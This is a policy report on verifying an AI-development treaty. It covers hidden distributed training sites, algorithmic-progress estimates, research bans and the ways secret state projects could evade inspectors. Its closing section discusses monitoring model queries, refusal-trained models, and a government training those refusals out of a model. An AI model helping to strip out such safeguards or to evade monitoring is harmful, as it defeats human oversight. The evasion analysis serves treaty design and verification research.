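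The simulation covers only pre-training, which Rahman considers the hardest stage to distribute. Reinforcement learning is easier because most machines only generate attempts at tasks. In INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines generated attempts for training a 32-billion-parameter model. Kryś and colleagues note that the finished model seemed to perform worse than the one it started from, though they could not tell whether distributed training was the cause.

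### Larger hidden sites and declared data centres

A government that was already hiding data centres would have little reason to limit each site to 16 chips. Sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents also look much like ordinary buildings from outside. Under Epoch AI's rule, training across ten of them would need about 1.6 times as much computation as training at a single site with the same total capacity. A run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 18 days instead of 12, plus any time lost to communication. This is a more serious problem for a verifier than Rahman's networks, because splitting a cluster into ten parts makes each part much harder to see and reduces efficiency by only about a third.

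The same rule applies to spare capacity at declared data centres. If a government freed up 300 chips at each of 100 sites, the 30,000 chips would do the work of about 12,000 chips in one place. The sites would have to send training updates through cables that inspectors could monitor or restrict.

Low-communication methods also weaken limits on data flow. Under the limit of 200 kilobytes per second considered earlier, one uncompressed update for a 405-billion-parameter model, at 32 bits per parameter, would take about 94 days to send. With Covenant-72B's compression, it would take about 15 hours. A run with as many exchanges as Covenant-72B, about 5,500, would still need almost ten years to send its updates. If the sites exchanged updates only every 500 steps, that would fall to about seven months. Nobody has shown that this much compression works with such long gaps in a model of that size,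 but a limit that looks strict enough today may become too loose.

### Countermeasures

Rahman rated six ways of preventing this kind of evasion and gave separate ratings for states.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
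| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

No measure is rated "high" against a state. Rahman thinks that a determined government could defeat any single measure but that several together could expose a covert adversary.

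A chip registry is useful because distributed training wastes computation, so a cheater needs more chips. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication methods change how a developer can use compute but do not reduce how much it needs. Still, a registry could miss very few chips if it were to prevent the smaller cases. The 75,296 chips in the 10^26 case are about 0.4% of the roughly 20 million in the world, and the 544 chips in the 10^25 case are less than 0.003%.

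Using more sites raises the risk of exposure, because each one needs equipment, installation and repairs. Meta had about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours when it trained Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, 544 chips would have about 190 failures in 740 days, or one every four days. The 75,296 chips in the largest case would have about 36 a day. Software could handle some failures, but others would require visits from technicians, who might reveal the site.

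If each site has an independent 2% chance of exposure over the two years, a cheat with two sites has a 4% chance of having at least one exposed. The chance rises to 50% with 34 sites, and exposure is almost certain with 625. MIRI was confident that such an operation could not stay secret, partly because it thought the operation would need tens of thousands of sites. Rahman's paper, published a month later, gives a figure of 34 sites for 10^25 FLOP. Whistleblower programmes are rated "low" against states because a programme run by one country cannot easily reach people working on another government's secret project.

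Inspecting one site could produce evidence that leads to the others, but it would not necessarily stop the training, because training that uses newer methods can continue after losing a site. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time.

Capping internet speeds would make evasion far more expensive. In the simulation, reaching 10^25 FLOP costs $31 million at 100 megabits per second and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second. But a cap that low would affect every household and business, and a state that wanted to cheat could exempt its own sites. Monitoring traffic would be even less effective because most internet traffic is encrypted and the sites need no more capacity than an ordinary home.

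### A limit on memory

Existing and proposed rules measure clusters by processing speed alone, which leaves a gap because some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty of NVIDIA's A100 chips count as slightly fewer than 16 H100s under these rules, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, while 16 H100s have 1,280. Training takes roughly 14 to 16 bytes of memory per parameter in Rahman's examples, so the A100s can hold a model with about 250 billion parameters and the H100s one with about 91 billion.

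Rahman proposes registering any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory, and MIRI has added this to its draft agreement. Ordinary research workstations and single servers would stay below the limit. He estimates that the change would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about 50%, and that a cheater would need about five times as many sites to get a model of the same quality. The second effect is much larger, because small sites cost $800,000 to $900,000 each whichever of the newer chips they use, so five times as many would cost more than four times as much.

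The limit has no effect in the 10^24 case, where the cheapest arrangement is already two sites with 16 H100s each, so it would not protect the threshold in the agreement it amends.

Its effect elsewhere depends on how badly training suffers when several sites share one copy of a model. Pluralis-8B suggests that such training can still be fairly efficient. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages and gave each machine only one, so that people could contribute consumer graphics cards. They compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. The run reached 63% of the efficiency of an H100 data centre, even though machines left more than 600 times in 40 days. Rahman's simulation predicts much worse results from splitting models this way, though for a model with 180 billion parameters instead of 8.6 billion. Larger models may even be easier to split, because computation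 grows faster than communication as a model gets wider.

A more radical method would reduce the need for memory further by training each block of a model separately, with its own goal. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) tested this on a small language model, and each machine needed only a few gigabytes of memory. The model's prediction error was 1.36, close to the 1.32 of a conventionally trained one. These were tiny experiments by a company promoting the method, and the best result came from a single computer. If the method worked for large models, a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes would no longer restrict the size of the model that small sites could train together.

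## Measurements of algorithmic progress

Limits on compute or memory are fixed numbers, but developers need less hardware to reach a given level of ability as methods improve. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that much of it may come from better training data.

Suppose a capability takes C_0 FLOP to train today, and better methods divide that requirement by g every year. After t years, the requirement is:

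C(t) = C_0 / g^t

If the compute needed to train a model falls by a factor of g each year, it falls by a factor of F in ln F / ln g years. If g is 3, a model that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^25 in two years. Most published estimates of g lie between 2 and 60, and each has a very wide margin of error.

### Fits to past models

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. The paper fits an equation relating how well each model predicted text to its size, training data and date, and finds that the pre-training compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, so g was about 3. Epoch AI reports that after a later update to the data, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 64.

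The equation treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date, but the companies with the most compute often had the best methods, so it is hard to separate the effects of compute and methods. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could therefore be much slower or faster than the estimate.

### A common scale for benchmarks

Benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, measure something closer to what a treaty cares about, but leading models soon score near 100% on each one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of ability. They then related each model's ability, S, to its training compute:

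S = k ln C + b

Here k is the gain in ability from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same S with less compute, and the requirement falls by a factor of:

g = e^(Δb / k)

The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of different sizes within a generation use the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a g of about 6. But the estimates of g from the individual generations were 5, 4 and 20, and their confidence intervals together ran from 1 to 50. The estimate of k also relies on just 12 models.

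In the same data, leading models have been improving by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods account for about 0.3 of that. If methods kept improving at this rate, holding training compute constant would only cut the pace of improvement roughly in half.

### The cost of catching up

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures progress more directly, by tracking the lowest training compute that any developer had needed so far to reach each level of ability. After one company reaches a level, others usually match it with less compute. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures ability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average factor of 57, rounded to 60 in the title.

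The average is sensitive to outliers. Rates at individual levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000 a year. The highest rate was measured from xAI's Grok 3, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less estimated compute. AI methods did not improve that much in a week, so Grok 3 must have used compute inefficiently. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B lowers the average to 44 but leaves the median at 16, so the median is more reliable.

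*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from Alibaba, which avoids differences between companies. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

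Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who helped write *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, criticised the method as too sensitive to small choices, but agreed that 3 is too low for catching up. MIRI and Shah then each forecast how little compute a model would have used to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by 29 September 2026, a year after its release. MIRI forecast a twentieth of the original compute and Shah about a thirteenth, so their expectations were much closer than the argument over 3 and 60 suggests.

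### Why the estimates differ

The studies count different things. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, while MIRI's figures include gains from post-training but mostly leave out the compute it uses. MIRI's figures also use each reasoning model's best score, which the model may reach by computing for much longer when it answers. This makes its training look more efficient than it was. Developers may also tune newer models to do well on popular benchmarks.

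Another difference is that Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a larger model, while MIRI included them because developers will normally use existing models to build new ones. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute.

| Source | What it measures | Estimate of g | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
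| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Ability on benchmarks, without distilled models | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200, around an overall guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |

These estimates are not independent. Anson Ho led both papers in the table and wrote the Epoch AI essay, and MIRI used Epoch AI's figures for training compute.

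The rate of progress that matters for a treaty depends on what a violator wants to build. The faster catch-up rate applies to a government that wants to match an existing model, because it can train on that model's answers. This technique, called distillation, is much less useful for building a model more capable than any that exists, because there is no better model to copy. A verifier should therefore expect hidden projects to approach the current frontier quickly and move beyond it more slowly.

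### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested this by training small models with and without particular improvements. Most improvements saved less than half the compute at any scale. The main exception was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew as training runs got larger.

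The researchers extended this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale, they estimated that progress since 2012 had three parts:

- Moving from the LSTM to an early transformer: 352-fold
- Balancing model size and training text better: 3.7-fold
- All the other improvements they counted: 2.6-fold

These gains multiply to about 3,400-fold, or roughly 2.1-fold a year. The 2024 paper had estimated 22,000-fold for the same period. For training runs of only 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be as little as 20-fold, which is less than chips improved in a decade.

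Small projects may therefore benefit less from algorithmic progress, but this does little to help a verifier. One H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit rate can do 10^16 operations in about 25 seconds. The draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP is about 77 times the scale at which the large gains already appear, so a hidden run near the limit would get nearly all the benefit of existing methods. The finding helps only with future methods that need runs far above the limit to be worthwhile. A small hidden cluster could not use those methods, and researchers without large clusters might never discover them.

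Smaller gains would also continue. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a 165-million-parameter model in which three improvements that work at any scale together cut the compute requirement 3.5-fold. Josephson expects such gains to make thresholds increasingly hard to set.

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used models with at most 29 million parameters, so their figures for large runs are long extrapolations. The experiments also did not test the effect of better training data, which may have driven much of the recent progress. Epoch AI notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than gains from scale do.

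The measured rate also depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. A modern type of transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as training runs grow, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold, so the rate of progress is zero. A high g in the past therefore doesn't guarantee that developers will keep finding better methods.

### How a fixed threshold loses its value

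Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that a training threshold works only if advanced models need clusters large enough for governments to monitor and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Algorithmic progress weakens both conditions. Governments then have to lower the threshold, which brings more sites, including smaller ones, under the rules.

The table shows how quickly this could happen. It assumes that the chips and the length of the training run stay the same.

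| g | Time until 100 chips can do the work of 10,000 | Compute needed today to match a 10^24 FLOP run two years from now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10 | 2.0 years | 10^26 FLOP |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP |

If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a training run at the draft agreement's limit would in two years produce a model as good as one that takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today, the size of the example run at the start of this report. The hardware would also be much harder to find, because developers would need fewer chips. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and conspicuous cooling equipment, while 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

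Three years of algorithmic progress have already reduced the compute needed to match a 2023 model trained at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 a year, a developer in 2026 could match that model with about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. At a factor of 6 a year, about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP would be enough. Not every developer will achieve these reductions. Training Covenant-72B still took a little over half the compute of the 2023 model it roughly matched, although distributed training made it somewhat less efficient.

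Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the threshold falls. They think two other methods would hold up better: monitoring known chips, since inspectors can check each one, and tracking new chips from the few factories that make them. If the threshold fell far enough, a country might build a secret factory for simpler chips, but they expect that factory to be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

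This may be too optimistic about known sites. By the earlier calculation, about 79 unaccounted chips could reach 10^24 FLOP within a year. If better methods forced governments to lower the limit to 10^23 FLOP, eight chips would be enough to reach it. At a site with 10,000 chips, inspectors would then have to account for all but 0.08% of the capacity, instead of all but 0.8%.

Better methods also make distributed training cheaper. In Rahman's simulation, a cheater needed 34 small sites and $31 million of hardware for a 10^25 FLOP training run, but only two sites and $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of six each year, a run that needs 10^25 FLOP would need only 10^24 about 15 months later.

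Barnett describes the end point as a dangerous model that somebody could train on a single consumer graphics chip, which would probably make limits on compute unworkable. Suppose such a model would take 10^27 FLOP to train today. One H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit rate can do about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so the requirement would have to fall about 79,000-fold for one chip to train the model in a year. That would take 10.3 years if the requirement fell 3-fold each year, or 2.8 years if it fell 60-fold each year. Nobody knows whether methods can improve that far. The dangerous model would also have to be very small, because an H100 has enough memory to train a model of only about five billion parameters in the usual way.

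Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse. The ratings are his own judgement, but the distinction makes sense because governments can collect chips but can't make researchers forget a method.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, is the best-known example of a developer training a capable model with less compute. Its final training run took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a less powerful version of the H100, according to Josephson. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released five months earlier, took 30.84 million H100 hours. A site with 1,000 chips would need about 116 days for DeepSeek-V3's run and three and a half years for Llama's.

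The hours also give a rough figure for compute. If an H800 counts as an H100 and runs at 40% of its 16-bit rate, the DeepSeek run comes to:

2.788 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP

This is less than half the EU's threshold, which Llama 3.1-405B exceeded almost fourfold. A regulator relying on the threshold alone would presume Llama, but not DeepSeek-V3, to be a systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3's training run would still have used four times the compute allowed by the draft agreement.

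The comparison exaggerates the general rate of progress. An elevenfold saving in five months would be more than 300-fold a year, far above the main estimates. Shah notes a widespread belief that Meta used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so Llama was easy to beat. Both figures also leave out earlier experiments and failed runs. The conversion from hours to FLOP is uncertain because DeepSeek did some of its calculations in less precise arithmetic.

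Josephson credits DeepSeek's efficiency mainly to methods that work best in large runs. A very small hidden cluster would gain less from them, but a site with 1,000 chips might gain a great deal.

### Why a verifier cannot simply measure the rate

Outsiders know about DeepSeek-V3's efficiency because DeepSeek released the model and published its training hours. A secret state project would do neither. Even commercial developers often keep their methods and training compute private. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* leaves out many leading models, such as OpenAI's o1, because no good compute estimate exists for them.

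A verifier who knew how much compute was used to train a model still couldn't work out what the model can do. The move to reasoning models brought gains equivalent to about ten times more pre-training compute on some benchmarks, according to an estimate that Epoch AI cites. A distilled model can also be much better than its own training compute suggests, because that figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model it learned from.

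The remaining option is to test finished models and look for a sudden improvement. Ho and colleagues tried this on simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. Their method usually detected the change within two to three months. When progress had not sped up, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If one in ten of the periods examined contained a real acceleration, and the method caught every one, only about 23% of its alarms would be real.

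Even that test needs a steady supply of new models with published scores, and a treaty that halted development would leave few or none. A government that had privately found a better method could keep using it until someone obtained its model or noticed what the model was doing.

Negotiators would therefore have to guess g in advance and leave a margin for error. Epoch AI's 80% range of 2 to 50 means that after one year, a dangerous model might need between a half and a fiftieth of the compute it needs today. Governments that reviewed the threshold annually and wanted it to hold even at the top of that range would have to set it at a fiftieth of the level they considered dangerous. If progress were slow, they would spend much of their effort monitoring harmless work.

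### When better methods help the larger side

Better methods also help whoever has the most compute. If monitored companies have 66 times as much compute as a secret project, and both use the same methods, faster progress doesn't change that ratio. The larger side may even gain more, because some methods work best at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues point out.

This helps a treaty like the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which assumes that governments would find 98.5% of existing chips, giving the ratio of 66 found chips to each hidden one. The monitored companies could stay ahead and use their stronger models for defence.

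It helps much less if the danger depends on what a model can do rather than on who is ahead. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous even if a better model exists elsewhere. Epoch AI describes how novices could soon afford to train such a model if progress is fast enough.

The advantage also disappears if the larger side has agreed to stop. A secret project whose private methods improved 6-fold a year would cancel out a 66-fold disadvantage in chips in about 2.3 years, and at 60-fold a year it would take about one year. But those rates come from a whole industry whose developers learned from each other's work and ran experiments on large clusters. A secret team with 1.5% of the chips would probably improve its methods more slowly.

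## Studies of whether algorithmic research can be limited and checked

Limits on computation become less effective as AI methods improve, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better methods. They say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but see no alternative, because governments would otherwise have to keep lowering the limits until they covered ordinary home computers. It is unclear whether anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. They also worry about sudden breakthroughs, which would give inspectors little warning.

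Research is harder to check than chips, which inspectors can count, lock in a room and recheck later. An idea can stay in one person's head, is easy to copy, and can't be taken back from people who have learned it. Some ideas, such as the compression method behind Covenant-72B, can be described in a sentence. Inspectors therefore have to look for the people who work on an idea, the experiments that test it and the training runs that use it.

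### The computation behind 36 innovations

If useful research needed large clusters, monitoring chips would limit it too. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he estimated the total computation used in the experiments reported in the original paper and recorded the hardware's speed. Some papers gave too little detail for an estimate.

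The table shows five of the innovations. The last column assumes that each H100 runs at 40% of its 16-bit rate.

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP for the experiments | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 47 minutes |
| Transformer | Basic design of most language models | 4 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
| RMSNorm | Keeps a model's internal values in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 12 hours |
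| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step of the transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 54 hours |
| ZeRO | Spreads training data and parameters over many chips | Negligible | – |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Several of these reorganise a calculation without changing its result, so researchers can test them without training a whole model. The tests may still need many chips at once. The hardware used to test ZeRO, for example, was about as fast as 50 H100s.

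Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under each of two strict caps. One limits a project's total operations to roughly 10^21 FLOP, the amount used to train the 2019 language model GPT-2. The other limits hardware to eight H100s. Each cap would still have allowed about half of the innovations. On Barnett's curves, the share rises to about two-thirds at 16 H100s, the most that the draft agreement allows without registration.

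The transformer would have passed both caps easily, although it probably brought the largest single gain in efficiency since 2012. A cap that blocks half of all innovations may therefore block much less than half of the progress. A hardware cap also doesn't limit how long researchers run their chips. At the rate used in the table, eight H100s can do 10^21 operations in under four days, so they could run about 100 projects of that size in a year.

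The caps might have more effect in the future. Among innovations that took a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used roughly doubled each year. If both trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. But these figures measure the computation researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Companies were buying many more chips during these years, and projects with more hardware tended to do more operations.

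Estimates based on published successes also understate how much computation the research took. They leave out failed experiments, the earlier work that each innovation built on, and most of the later tests that showed it worked in large models. They also leave out innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to limit their use of computation. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that need less computation to develop.

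Barnett concludes that caps on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would have to combine them with laws. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants such laws, and no independent group appears to have repeated the study. But most of its estimates come from public papers, so others could check them.

### What the draft agreement bans

The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that could make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on distributed training that could escape monitoring, on more efficient AI chips and on better ways to make them. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. An international body would decide which restricted research could continue under monitoring and which would be banned. Governments could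 not fund, host, teach or publish banned research.

Scher and colleagues think the number of people to watch is manageable. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI, but few of them could advance the field.

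Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on similar ones. Inspectors would track where these people work, and auditors would work inside selected organisations, including ones that used to develop AI. Inspectors would also review the methods used in approved training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

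*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) expands these ideas into a list of 28 measures. For companies that inspectors already know about, Scher favours software that reads all of a company's code but reports only possible violations, which would protect the company's other secrets. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the software. Such measures suit companies that want to stay in business, but a secret government project would never register with the inspectors.

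### How a secret group could avoid notice

If a government assigned 20 researchers and 16 H100s to forbidden work, the chips alone would not break the draft agreement. At 40% of their 16-bit rate, the chips could do about 2 × 10^23 operations a year, enough for 200 projects the size of the GPT-2 cap. Scher describes the even smaller clusters behind half of Barnett's innovations as "effectively undetectable".

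Publications would reveal little about a secret government research group. Inspectors who searched scientific papers and public code for forbidden methods might find academics who openly oppose the ban, but a government group would not publish its forbidden work. A researcher's sudden silence would not stand out, because under a ban everyone in the field would have stopped publishing. The group could also publish legal work on medical imaging as cover.

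Employment records are more useful because experts are scarce. Barnett suggests in *The Closing Window* that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. But suppose inspectors track 5,000 researchers, 20 of whom have joined a secret programme, and cannot confirm what another 5% are doing for ordinary reasons. They would have to investigate 250 innocent people as well as the 20. If they tracked 70,000 researchers, they would have 3,500 innocent people to investigate. The government could also give its researchers genuine part-time jobs at a hospital or university, or train new graduates whom inspectors are not tracking.

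Inspectors could use interviews to test whether people can keep up a false story, questioning colleagues separately and comparing their accounts with travel and computer records. But under the draft, the researcher's own government may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. An official's presence protects honest scientists from foreign pressure, but it also reminds anyone who is lying what the government expects. Scher suggests research into better lie detection, but notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

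Whistleblowers could reveal a project that leaves no physical trace. The draft would offer them and their families asylum, and Scher also proposes large financial rewards. The chance that someone comes forward depends heavily on the group's size. If each member independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project each year, a group of 20 has a 45% chance of exposure over three years, and a group of 200 has a 99.8% chance. A government can lower these odds by choosing loyal people, watching their families and telling most of them only what they need to know. Scher still expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways to find secret projects.

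A suspected site might not be inspected, because the draft requires the agreement's executive council to approve each such inspection by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. After approval, the host government would have up to 24 hours to grant access. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site during that time, but researchers inside could still erase their files. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Scher and colleagues accept that a determined intelligence service might miss a few researchers using common hardware.

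### From a small experiment to a large model

A secret group would have more trouble confirming that its ideas work in large models. Industry researchers cited by Scher say that many methods that look promising in small experiments fail at larger scale. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take years on only 16 H100s. The group would therefore need either a hidden data centre or access to a monitored one, where inspectors would review its methods.

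Reviewing training is one of the more promising checks on algorithmic research because inspectors look for new methods in use rather than for the research that produced them. This can work no matter who developed a method or where, as long as inspectors recognise it as new. A government could still disguise a new method as a known one, and inspectors cannot review training at a site they have not found.

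A government could also keep its discoveries secret until it left the agreement. If its methods improved threefold a year for two years while everyone else's stayed the same, each of its declared chips could then do the work of nine chips using the old methods. Secret research therefore shortens the warning time before an open violation, even if the government has no hidden data centres and inspectors can account for every large cluster.

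### Slowing research without stopping it

A ban could be worthwhile even if some secret work continued. Most companies obey the law, investors avoid illegal businesses, and few academics would risk prison to write a paper. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on advanced AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

How much that would slow progress depends on how progress responds to research effort. If algorithmic efficiency now triples each year, a tenfold saving in computation takes about two years. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the same saving would take 21 years. But if progress depended on the square root of effort, as it might if researchers often duplicate each other's work, it would take under seven years. The remaining research would also be unusually dangerous, because domestic police would not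 stop a government that ignores the treaty from continuing its own work.

Ending open publication would mainly stop other countries from learning easily from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of two rivals that pause AI development, in which the one behind advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader. A pause is sustainable while the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating does not exceed each country's gain from cooperating. As computing power grows during the pause, a secret project could catch up with the frozen leading models faster, leaving less time to respond.

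In Gan's numerical example, the pause is sustainable for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. Adding joint safety research instead, with checks that each side does its share, extends it to 25.5 months. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they illustrate why slowing research or making checks cheaper could usefully prolong the agreement without making it permanent.

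Secrecy among scientists may once have had such an effect. In 1940, physicists outside Germany withheld a paper showing that graphite was suitable for a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity, according to a history cited in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). Nobody can know how the German project would have gone with the correct figure. Much of the basic science was already public by then, as it is for AI today. Scher expects secrecy to delay rivals at first but not to provide lasting assurance, partly because open research may be only several months behind the leading companies.

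### Scientific freedom and unclear boundaries

A research ban in the United States would face a serious constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a rule against publishing AI research as a prior restraint, meaning the government stops speech before it happens. Courts presume such rules unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government would have to convince a judge that a paper on training methods meets this standard, even though the danger might be years away and depend on how others used the paper.

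Past cases do not settle whether a ban would be constitutional in the United States. In *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, a researcher challenged rules that required a licence before he could publish an encryption program, and a federal district court agreed that they restricted his speech. The dispute never reached the Supreme Court. Nuclear secrecy offers some support for a ban, because American law has classified nuclear weapons design information by default since 1946, whoever produces it, but the courts have never finally decided whether that rule is constitutional. An American court could therefore strike down a ban while the other parties were still enforcing theirs.

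The ban's scope is also hard to define exactly. A hospital's engineers might find a way to train a scan-reading model with half the usual computation. Their purpose is legal, but the same method might work for a general-purpose chatbot. Scher and colleagues would let an international body interpret and revise the ban's scope, and researchers could ask for a ruling in advance. That would help honest researchers, but nobody can reliably predict where a line of research will lead. A dishonest government could also call its project medical research and dispute any other classification.

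Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government able to track researchers could abuse that power for political repression or to suppress legitimate science, but they argue that uncontrolled development of superintelligence would concentrate power far more. That argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is realistic. The risk of abuse also varies by method. A confidential telephone line for whistleblowers intrudes much less than software that records everything on a scientist's computer.

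### AI systems that do research

Most of these checks assume that people do the research, which is starting to change. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May 2026. In September 2026, the company said Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said, also in September, that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled person a few days.

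The companies measured all of this themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26% figure. Writing most of the code is not doing most of the research, since people still choose the problems and judge the results. OpenAI's agents needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

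If the trend continues, a secret project will need fewer people. By the earlier calculation, cutting the group from 20 people to five would reduce the chance that a whistleblower exposes the project within three years from 45% to 14%. The AI systems that replace the other researchers would not leave or reveal the project, at least if their operators control them. Tracking employment would also become less useful, because five people are easier to hide and might not need to be famous experts.

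But the project would need more chips, both to run enough copies of a model to replace a large laboratory and to run the experiments those copies propose. Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of computation for experiments would slow automated research. If it is the main constraint, an ambitious project would have to grow well beyond 16 H100s. A site with 1,000 H100s would clearly break the draft agreement, but from outside its cooling equipment would still look like a hospital's. The extra computation therefore makes a project easier to find only if the project grows large or inspectors can trace its chips.

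A small project could still get a lot of help from an AI model skilled at AI research, because such a model would be nearly as easy to copy and hide as an idea. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of only a few chips can run it afterwards. The parameters of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

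Monitoring is more practical at declared data centres. Software could read users' questions and a model's answers, and flag work on forbidden methods. This raises fewer legal objections than reading scientists' private messages, but users could disguise their questions. Scher also suggests allowing chips to run only approved models, or limiting computer code to 5% of a new model's training data so that it learns less about programming. Scher and Thiergart propose building models that refuse to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. A government that has a model's parameters could also try to train the refusals out of it.

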